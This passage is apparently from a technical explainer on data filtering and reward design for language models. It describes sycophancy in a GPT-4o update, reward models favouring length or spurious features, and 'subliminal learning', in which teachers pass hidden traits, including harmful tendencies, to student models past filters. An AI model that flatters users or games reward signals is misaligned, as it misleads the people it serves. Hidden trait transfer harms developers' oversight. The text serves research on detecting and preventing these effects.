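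Even so, a filtered model could answer the questions when its prompt contained a passage with the answer, so filtering the training data doesn't replace redacting the input.

Removing whole documents also discards the harmless sentences in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while leaving biology intact, and they tried two methods. *Loss masking* keeps a medical token in the input but does not train the model to predict it. *Removal* also replaces the token in the input with a placeholder.

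Filtering tokens hurt the models' performance in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. In the largest models (1.8 billion parameters), removing tokens reduced medical ability about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. These factors are based on how well the models predict medical text, which the filter interferes with directly, so the exam results are more persuasive. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

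### Why tone and prejudice are harder

These results apply only partly to inflammatory tone. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones, and prompts that contained examples of bad behaviour could still elicit it. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis, which fits the evidence so far, is that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but not for *propensities* such as toxicity, which require no special knowledge. A model can't easily work out a laboratory technique it has never read about, but it already has most of the words for an insult if it knows ordinary English.

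Token filtering has a similar problem. "Catheter" is almost always a medical word, but no single word in "people like her never last in this job" is prejudiced on its own.

Prejudice can also appear as a pattern across documents. Even if a firm's managers preferred men, each rejection letter in its hiring files may be polite and each decision defensible, so a filter that checks one file at a time will find nothing to remove. The firm would have to compare outcomes for similar applicants, then correct or rebalance the records.

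### The case for keeping some toxic text

Filtering toxic text out of training data can make a model worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on data filtered at different thresholds. The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. This is a serious drawback for a company that wants its model to flag abusive messages as well as avoid writing them.

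*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the amount of toxic text in the training data. Models trained on more of it classified toxic content better, and their internal representation of toxicity overlapped less with other features. They wrote more toxic text at first, but this was easier to reduce with later treatment, perhaps because removing a more separate representation disturbs other features less. Too much toxic text, however, could make toxicity harder to control again.

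This is evidence against removing everything toxic from a general model's early training data, if the developer will reduce the model's toxicity afterwards. It doesn't justify keeping abuse in the examples that teach a customer-service model how to reply.

The results were different for medical data. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, those with medical tokens filtered out of their original training data refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other questions. They suggest that the filtered models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Filtering out toxic sentences doesn't make their words unfamiliar, because the same words also occur in harmless sentences.

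Loss masking might be a compromise for toxic text, since the model could read an insult without learning to write it. But Rathi and Radford tested it only on medicine. Models trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model in their refusal test.

### Traits that pass through a filter

All of these filters depend on the unwanted signal being visible in the text. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a "student" model trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model can acquire a trait of the teacher even if nothing in those outputs mentions it.

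In the original design, the researchers told the teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was in the wrong format or referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student, when asked for its favourite animal, chose the owl 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers also removed numbers with negative associations.

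A partial explanation is that the instruction about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Because the student starts from the same weights, the adjustments that help it reproduce those numbers may also make "owl" a more likely answer. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem does not show that the trait will become strong enough to notice.

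Gisler and colleagues tested whether one model can pass a trait to another through ordinary sentences whose meaning is fixed. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words related to the trait. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases. This copy named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction.

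In a repeat of the test with sentences that insulted dolphins, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures," the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. However, the neutral teacher's paraphrases of these insults did not make a student like dolphins any less, so the insults themselves did little to lower the preference.

Of the five animals tested, the effect was strongest for dolphins. It was 11.1 points for eagles, below 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Two models judged the paraphrases, but no people checked them systematically, so slight changes in meaning may have gone unnoticed. The result is still a reason for caution in step 5 of the procedure, because a model that rewrites hostile posts puts its own wording into the training data and may pass on its traits.

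### Testing a student for a hidden trait

An auditor who asks only a simple question about the suspected trait can miss it, so auditors should ask about related traits too. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on data from teacher models with various favourite colours, cities and animals, and measured how much the probability of each possible answer rose. In 75.3 percent of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, training on data from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

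A change of system prompt can also hide the trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on number sequences from the one before. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations had still shifted in the direction associated with the trait. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three starting teachers based on how many of the teachers' outputs passed the format filter.

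### How fragile the effect is

The same experiment suggests that subliminal learning depends heavily on the setting. Gisler and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues found weaker transmission when the student's prompts were worded differently from the teacher's. The effect also varies from animal to animal and from model to model, for no known reason.

The method of fine-tuning may matter even more. Many of these experiments used *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that LoRA causes the effect. According to Vo and colleagues, the effect disappeared in that study when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect reliably only with LoRA, but they see this as a clue to the mechanism, not proof of an artefact. The early results on GPT-4.1 models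 cannot settle the question, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

Most of the evidence also comes from teacher and student models with the same origin. In the original experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a base model or were closely matched in behaviour. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by generating training data with a model from a different family. This may not eliminate the risk, because a blog post by Draganov and colleagues reported transfer between different base models through ordinary language. However, that text still contained associations with the trait that a better filter might have caught.

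### Finding and removing the trait

A developer might be able to calculate which examples carry a trait even when readers can't tell. *Data attribution* estimates how far training on a given example pushes the model's weights towards a particular behaviour, such as answering "dog". In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three such methods on three open models, with three animals for each.

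The results were inconsistent. For dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, training on the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens produced the whole effect, so the method had found the right ones. For elephants in the same model, the scores separated the tokens much less clearly, and the researchers could not explain why. Removing whole examples was even less reliable, and in the OLMo model the scores were almost useless except for dogs.

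*Divergence tokens* were usually a better guide. These are the few places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. But finding them takes several teachers with known preferences, and attribution requires the developer to name the behaviour in advance, so neither method helps much against a trait nobody suspects.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for finding a teacher model's unknown trait. The method relies on the trait affecting every task in much the same way, while useful skills differ from task to task.

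1. Have the suspect teacher generate datasets for several unrelated tasks.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and record the change in its weights, Δ.
3. Calculate the average change, Δ̄, and the covariance matrix S, which describes how the changes vary between tasks.
4. Compute S⁻¹Δ̄ and scale it to length 1. This is the estimated direction of the trait, û.

Suppose the trait adds 1 on average to the weights in one direction, with a variance of 0.01 between tasks, and a skill adds 5 on average in another direction, with a variance of 5. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. If the two vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. This gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

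The developer can then replace a weight change Δ with Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û. This is the same kind of subtraction as in concept erasure, applied once to the weights instead of to every activation. At α = 1, it removes all of the change along û. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the animal preference without harming performance on a task not used to estimate û. Much larger values, above about 5, made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which let the researchers identify the trait.

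The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, and it needs several datasets from one teacher. Egan and colleagues tested it on one model, with LoRA, and on simple preferences that the same instruction had produced in every task. They did not test a trait that appears only under certain conditions.

A developer can also examine the source of the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated each example and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Testing will not reveal a trait nobody thinks to test for, but it is easier than looking for traces of a trait in millions of harmless sentences.

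### Signals in preference labels

A teacher model may be able to pass a signal to a student without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love cats, served as the judge. The researchers calculated how much the instruction raised the probability of each sequence, then labelled the sequence with the largest rise as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

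They trained the student on 30,000 of these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from preference data without a separate reward model. On the study's measure, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. When they swapped the labels, it was 7.9 points lower than the control's. Because both runs used the same pairs, the difference must come from the labels. The effect was larger for lions and weakest for pandas. Fine-tuning on the preferred sequences alone barely changed the preference for cats.

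Unlike an ordinary LLM judge, the judge in this experiment never gave a verdict, and the researchers needed access to its probabilities. Magistrali and colleagues have only preliminary results for judges that answer in words. The experiment therefore shows that labels can carry a trait, but not that everyday judging transmits one.

Preference data can also transmit a trait through the choice of pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects pairs from an existing dataset. It favours pairs in which an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, makes a model lean more strongly towards the answer already labelled as preferred. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but training on them made several models more sycophantic or more prone to harmful behaviour than training on a random selection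 did. Unlike the number sequences, these pairs transferred the trait to students of a different origin from the model that selected them, so a judge from another family would not have prevented the transfer.

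## Keeping the signal out of the reward

Filtering the training text does not help much if the reward then favours the wrong answers. OpenAI believes this happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users so much that the company withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

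An added signal can reverse the ranking of two answers even if the older signals stay the same. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the candid answer ranks higher, 0.84 to 0.66. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer ranks higher, 0.75 to 0.60.

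OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to get good ratings through flattery would do well in it.

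OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company does not give a figure for how much the new prompt helped.

OpenAI is less sure of the cause than of the events themselves. It writes that "we believe" the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It calls its view that each change may have contributed an "early assessment". OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Training the same model without the thumbs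 signal and comparing the two would test that signal's effect, but neither statement reports such a comparison.

OpenAI had better evidence in a later case. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common, and that two-thirds of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5 percent of responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained such words with outputs that did not, which is close to a test with counterfactual pairs. One reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures than to otherwise similar answers, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

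OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data to fix the problem. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality.

### How a reward model learns a spurious feature

Reward models usually learn from preference data by minimising the *Bradley–Terry loss*. For N labelled pairs, with y⁺ as the preferred answer to prompt x and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

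L = −(1/N) Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the predicted probability of a preference, as before. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

Suppose the longer answer wins 70 percent of pairs, and a reward model can see only the length of each answer. All it can learn is a fixed gap d between the longer and the shorter answer. Its average loss is

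L(d) = −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7. That gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 if the model ignores length. A larger gap raises the loss again, to 0.73 at d = 2.

A gap of 0.85 can have a large effect once a policy trains on it. If β is the weight of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, then in theory the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the original model was equally likely to give two answers, then with β = 1 the best policy favours the longer one by 7 to 3, the same ratio as in the human labels. With β = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost always gives the longer answer. Real training rarely reaches this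 optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction.

A real reward model receives the whole answer as input, so it doesn't have to rely on length, but it may do so anyway. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained one on a dataset in which the preferred texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707). Its scores on a separate benchmark still rose with length (correlation 0.53). By contrast, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, found that ordinary reward models for mathematics gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions. A developer should therefore measure the direction of the bias before correcting it.

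### Why length is partly informative

People who label answers often have instructions to choose the more informative one, and more informative answers are usually longer. A preference for longer answers can therefore be partly a preference for better ones.

Suppose the longer answer adds a useful fact in 50 of 100 pairs and only padding in the other 50. It wins 40 of the first 50 pairs and 30 of the second, for a total of 70. The simplest correction is to balance the data by randomly discarding 40 of the 70 pairs that the longer answer won, so that it wins half of the remaining 60. The table shows how this changes the reward gap that best fits each kind of pair.

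| What the longer answer adds | Pairs | Won by the longer answer | Reward gap before balancing | Reward gap after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful fact | 50 | 40 | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| Padding | 50 | 30 | 0.41 | −0.44 |
| Both kinds together | 100 | 70 | 0.85 | 0 |

Length no longer predicts the winner in the balanced data, but the correction is too large. The reward for a useful fact has fallen by more than half, and a padded answer now scores lower than an equally good short one. The true bias towards length is the 0.41 for padding. Subtracting only that would leave a gap of 0.98 for the useful fact and zero for the padding. To do this, the developer would have to know which pairs differ only in padding, which the labels don't record.

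The aim is therefore for length to have no effect on reward when quality stays the same. Length and reward should still be correlated if longer answers are better on average.

A flat penalty per token makes the same mistake. Li and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 per token during reinforcement learning, so 400 extra tokens lowered the reward by 0.4 points whether they were padding or the steps of a proof. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the penalty lowered the average score on nine benchmarks to 61.4, from 62.8 for the baseline, and accuracy on school mathematics problems to 76 percent, from 84. With a second starting model, the average rose by about a point. The penalty takes almost no effort to apply, but its effect evidently depends on how much of the original length was useful.

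### Deleting biased pairs

Deletion should work better when the developer knows which labels are wrong. Li and colleagues planted false pairs in a set of about 72,000, with labels that favoured a bold or list version of an answer only because of its formatting. These pairs made up about 2 percent of the data, but they led the reward model to prefer bold answers 89 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent. A neutral model would be near 50 percent.

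After Li and colleagues removed the format-biased pairs, these preferences fell to 49 and 52.5 percent. Accuracy on four groups of ordinary comparisons also fell, by 4 to 8 points, and they conclude that simple deletion damages what the model learns. If they deleted only the planted pairs, though, it is surprising that losing 2 percent of the data, all of it mislabelled, did so much harm. Researchers should repeat the experiment before they give up on deletion.

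Developers don't have a list of the false pairs outside an experiment. OpenAI could filter out creature words once it knew about the goblins, but few people would have thought to look for them beforehand.

### Adding pairs that should tie

A developer can instead add pairs of answers that deserve equal scores and label them as ties. The loss for a tied pair with a score difference of d is

−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

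which is lowest at d = 0. If the two answers differ only in length, any preference for the longer one now increases the loss.

Adding ties shrinks the gap that the length-only model learns, but the original labels keep it above zero. If the model trains on equal numbers of ordinary pairs and ties, the loss is lowest where σ(d) is 0.6, the average of 0.7 and 0.5, so the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. With nine ties for every ordinary pair, the gap would still be 0.08. A model that reads the whole answer can do better, because it can use content to fit the ordinary labels while giving tied answers equal scores.

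The hard part is making pairs that differ only in spurious features. If a language model paraphrases an answer, it may drop a fact or correct a mistake, and then the label "tie" is wrong. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that mostly avoids rewriting answers to create its ties.

1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
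2. It makes one answer better or worse in a single quality and leaves the rest as close to the original as it can. For the question about red wine on a carpet, it might delete the warning to test the cleaner on a hidden corner. The label favours the version with the warning.
3. The method takes two answers and places both under an unrelated question, such as one about tax returns. Neither answer is any use there, so the label is a tie.
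4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and the final model trains on these together with the original data.

The developer doesn't have to name the spurious features. If two answers about carpets differ in length, flattery and how often they mention goblins, labeling them a tie discourages the model from rewarding any of those differences.

However, a reward model can learn from the third step to give equal scores to answers that miss the question and still prefer the longer of two answers that address it. Test results suggest that the training partly carries over to answers that address the question. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, for models built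 on Gemma-2-9B and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Crome | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from the safety questions. Crome did slightly worse than RRM on both kinds of chat, which matters here because flattery and padding are mainly problems in chat.

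A second benchmark tests for spurious features more directly. It applies 23 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant text. In a variant that compares two answers directly, Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23. But the changes still lowered Crome's accuracy by about 20 percent relative to the unaltered pairs, only slightly less than the 21.5 percent drop for RRM.

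Srivastava and colleagues also made ties by rewriting answers. In one version, a language model rewrote the rejected answer to have the preferred answer's content but keep its own style. These ties worked best on the benchmark of harmless changes, while ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. Adding any kind of tie worked better than using the pairs from step 2 alone.

None of these tests involved training a policy. In the closest one, each reward model picked the best of 32 answers. A GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's pick in 45 percent of cases and the standard model's in 22 percent, and the rest were ties.

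### Separating relevant from spurious features

Another approach changes the structure of the reward model rather than the data. CausalRM, from Yang and colleagues, operates on h, the vector that the model computes from a prompt and an answer.

1. An encoder turns h into two vectors. The first, c, is for relevant content, and the second, s, is for everything else.
2. The reward depends only on c. A penalty limits how much information c can carry.
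3. An extra component predicts from s which answer people preferred. Training improves its predictions but adjusts the encoder in the opposite direction, so that s reveals as little as possible about the preference.
4. A decoder rebuilds h from c and s together, which keeps the encoder from simply throwing information away.

To test this, the researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, then when only one answer in a pair has it, that answer is the preferred one about 94 percent of the time. This makes the phrase a strong shortcut for a reward model. In the test data, they added it to 30 percent of both preferred and rejected answers, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on clean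 data and on the altered data. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also try to improve the reward model's internal vectors.

| Reward model | Clean data (%) | Altered data (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6 | 59.2 | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 71.1 | 62.2 | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | −1.7 |

CausalRM's scores for mathematical solutions also hardly varied with length. In dialogue, the LLM judge, Qwen3-Max, preferred the policy trained with CausalRM in 55 percent of comparisons and the one trained with the standard model in 12 percent.

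These results are strong, but it isn't obvious why the method works. Nothing in its training marks the planted phrase as spurious. The phrase predicts people's choices, so step 3 should push it out of s, and step 4 should then push it into c, where it can affect the reward. The limit on information in c may remove some shortcuts, though InfoRM has a similar limit and lost more accuracy. Although c is called "causal", the encoder cannot learn from the labels alone whether people chose an answer for its phrase or for its content.

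The phrase is only a stock opening, though Yang and colleagues describe it as sycophantic. Flattery that varies with the user's opinion would be harder to separate, because it is part of the answer's content.

### Penalising information about a known bias

If the developer can name the spurious feature, training can penalise it directly. Li and colleagues use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero only if the two are independent. Let p be the reward model's prediction of which answer people prefer, and let b record the unwanted feature, such as which answer is longer. Their method, DIR, seeks to maximise

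I(p; prompt and answers) − λ · I(p; b)

The first term rewards accurate prediction, and in practice it becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second term penalises any connection between the prediction and b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The second term can't be calculated exactly, so a small additional network estimates it. The network learns to predict b from the difference between the reward model's vectors for the two answers. The estimate is large if the network predicts each pair's own b much better than the values of b from other pairs. Training alternates between this network and the reward model, which learns to keep the estimate low while still fitting the labels.

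Mutual information can detect patterns that correlation misses. For example, if a reward model preferred answers of about 300 words to both shorter and longer ones, its scores might not correlate with length. But for length, DIR records only which of two answers is longer, so it could miss this pattern too.

The correlation between length and reward fell modestly, from 0.53 to 0.47, the lowest of the methods Li and colleagues compared. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better. The correlation alone can't show how much is legitimate, so padding the same answer to different lengths would be a better test.

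The trained policy gave shorter answers, averaging 679 tokens on a chat benchmark instead of 754, and an LLM judge preferred them to the baseline's in 54 percent of comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average on the nine ability benchmarks rose by 3.4 points, but about three-quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, where the score rose from 33 to 56. On a reading test, the score fell from 66.5 to 62.

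DIR reduced the preference for the planted bold text and lists to 51 and 52 percent, without the general loss of accuracy that followed deletion. Li and colleagues also planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80 percent of a dataset, placing it in the preferred answer 70 percent of the time. When they attached it to the worse answer in the test pairs, the standard model's accuracy fell from 86.4 to 79.7 percent, and DIR's fell from 87.2 to 86.2 percent.

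The penalty has the same weakness as balancing. With a high enough λ, the reward model would discard everything that length indicates about an answer, including its quality. The developer has to choose λ by checking accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better. Penalizing one feature also leaves others untouched, and one bias can replace another during training.

### Scoring against a blinded answer

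Flattery is harder to identify than length because praise is sometimes deserved. A reward that penalized all praise would teach a model to be reluctant to praise good work. An answer is sycophantic if the model would have judged the work differently without knowing the user's opinion.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into the reward. Suppose a user writes "I really like this poem" and asks for a rating out of five.

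1. The model gives the poem a 4.
2. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt but keeps the poem and the request.
3. The model answers the edited prompt afresh.
4. The grader compares the two judgements. If the model again gives a 4, the praise does not depend on the user's opinion. If it gives a 2, the first answer gets a high score for sycophancy and therefore a lower reward.

The second answer is a blinded baseline, and the graded answer's distance from it becomes part of the training signal. The researchers grade discrimination the same way, by removing demographic details from the prompt. The method requires an extra answer for each one it grades, and it depends on an edit that removes only the opinion. A single extra answer is also a noisy estimate of the baseline.

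The sycophancy score is one of many scores in the reward. Gaebler and colleagues used a language model to turn Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in the experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, and the researchers estimated the weights from rankings that each model produced after reading the constitution.

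For Gemma 3 12B, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning its rankings favored sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. The researchers could change this single weight, whereas in an ordinary reward model the preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

They also penalised "performative independence", which means moving away from the user's opinion for show. This guards against the overcorrection in GPT-4.1, which sided against its users when told not to be sycophantic. As the penalty on both faults grew, the gap between ratings of work users said they liked and work they said they disliked shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank, but did not disappear, for a type of text not in the training data. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of what remained to imprecise grading.

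The experiments used the reward to pick the best of several prepared answers to each prompt, then trained the model to imitate those answers. The method still needs a test with reinforcement learning, where stronger pressure might lead the policy to find answers that fool the grader.

A reward made of fixed criteria can also keep out some biases. In a second experiment, a model recommended one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name, and the researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped as the share grew, and the bias spread to film recommendations. Policies trained with the weighted criteria changed little. The criteria could be used to record that a model treated men and women differently, but none covered which gender should get which job.

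The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the criteria. The ordinary reward models trained on 400 hiring pairs, all exposed to the alteration. The weighted model used 200 of these, together with unaltered rankings from three other tasks, which may have kept its weights stable. The reasoning behind the criteria is still sound, because a reward model can't easily learn a preference that its inputs don't allow it to express. However, a model limited to written criteria also can't reward a good quality that nobody wrote down.

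### What the grader sees

A grader cannot react to information it never receives, so the easiest protection is to control its input. This applies to LLM judges that label preference pairs and to those that score answers during training.

The grader should not see earlier scores, since a warning to ignore them may not be enough. It should not see the author's identity either, which it doesn't need unless the rule gives more credit to answers written by a newer model or a senior colleague. Labels such as "revised version" can reveal the same information.

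The grader also doesn't need instructions that were added only to generate answers for the experiment. Gaebler and colleagues told their models to write answers with particular ratings, so that each prompt had a varied set. They removed those instructions before ranking, and the grader compared every answer with the original prompt.

Some information is necessary for one score but harmful for another. Checking a mathematical solution doesn't require the information that the user is proud of it. Measuring sycophancy does, because the grader has to compare the results with and without the user's opinion. It is safer to use separate graders than to give one grader all the information and tell it to ignore the user's feelings when it checks the mathematics.

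The developer can enforce these rules by building each grader's input from a short list of permitted fields. Deleting forbidden fields from the full record is riskier because a new field gets through until somebody notices it. One such mistake occurred in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, where graders accidentally scored the models' reasoning text, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

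Developers can hide fields that contain facts about an answer, but a grader has to read the answer to judge it and so sees its length and tone. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who rates an answer with a thumbs up or down has already read any flattery in it. To keep these features out of the reward, the developer has to correct the labels or the reward model.

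## Checking what training does after a signal is removed

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an *audit distribution*, a fixed set of answers. But during training, the policy writes its own answers and moves towards whichever kind scores best. If a correction removes the reward for length but leaves one for sounding certain, the policy may stop padding its answers and start overstating its confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests on fixed answers can miss this shift.

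### A toy case

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question equally often. The reward model scores their quality correctly but adds bonuses of 1.5 for length and 1.5 for confidence. The developer then removes the length bonus.

| Answer | True quality | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Confidently wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

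In symbols, the theoretically best policy described earlier is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, β is again the weight of the drift penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the accurate, padded and confidently wrong answers have weights of e¹, e² and e^1.5 before the correction, or 2.72, 7.39 and 4.48. The trained policy gives these answers 19, 51 and 31 percent of the time, so its expected quality is 0.19 × 1 + 0.51 × 0.5, or 0.44. The correction lowers the padded answer's weight to 1.65. The padded answer then appears only 19 percent of the time, as the developer intended, but the wrong answer rises from 31 to 51 percent and expected quality falls to 0.40.

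Quality falls because the padded answer had a quality of 0.5 and the other two answers, which replace it, average 0.38. They share the probability it loses in proportion to their weights, so 38 percent goes to the accurate answer and 62 percent to the wrong one.

A test for length bias would compare the accurate answer with the padded one, and the reward model would pass because it used to score the padded answer higher and now scores the accurate one higher. Its overall ranking accuracy would not change, because it orders one of the three pairs correctly before the correction and one after it.

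Removing both bonuses would raise quality to 0.66. Removing only the confidence bonus would raise it to 0.58, so a developer who could fix just one bias would do better here to remove the confidence bonus than the length bonus.

The result also depends on the starting model. Suppose another model gives the accurate answer 48 percent of the time, the padded answer 48 percent and the wrong answer 4 percent. The same correction to the same reward model raises expected quality from 0.61 to 0.75, because most of the probability taken from the padded answer goes to the accurate one. The wrong answer's share still rises from 4 to 8 percent.

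### Possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the policy trained on the original reward. They compare the two policies on true quality and on every spurious feature that the correction did not target.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
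| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

In the toy case, the correction leads to substitution with the first starting model and contaminated success with the second.

### A length penalty in practice

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward came from an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt (here four) and training favours those that score above the group's average. From each reward they subtracted

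λ × (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, every 100 tokens cost an answer 8 points. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps and with β = 0.02.

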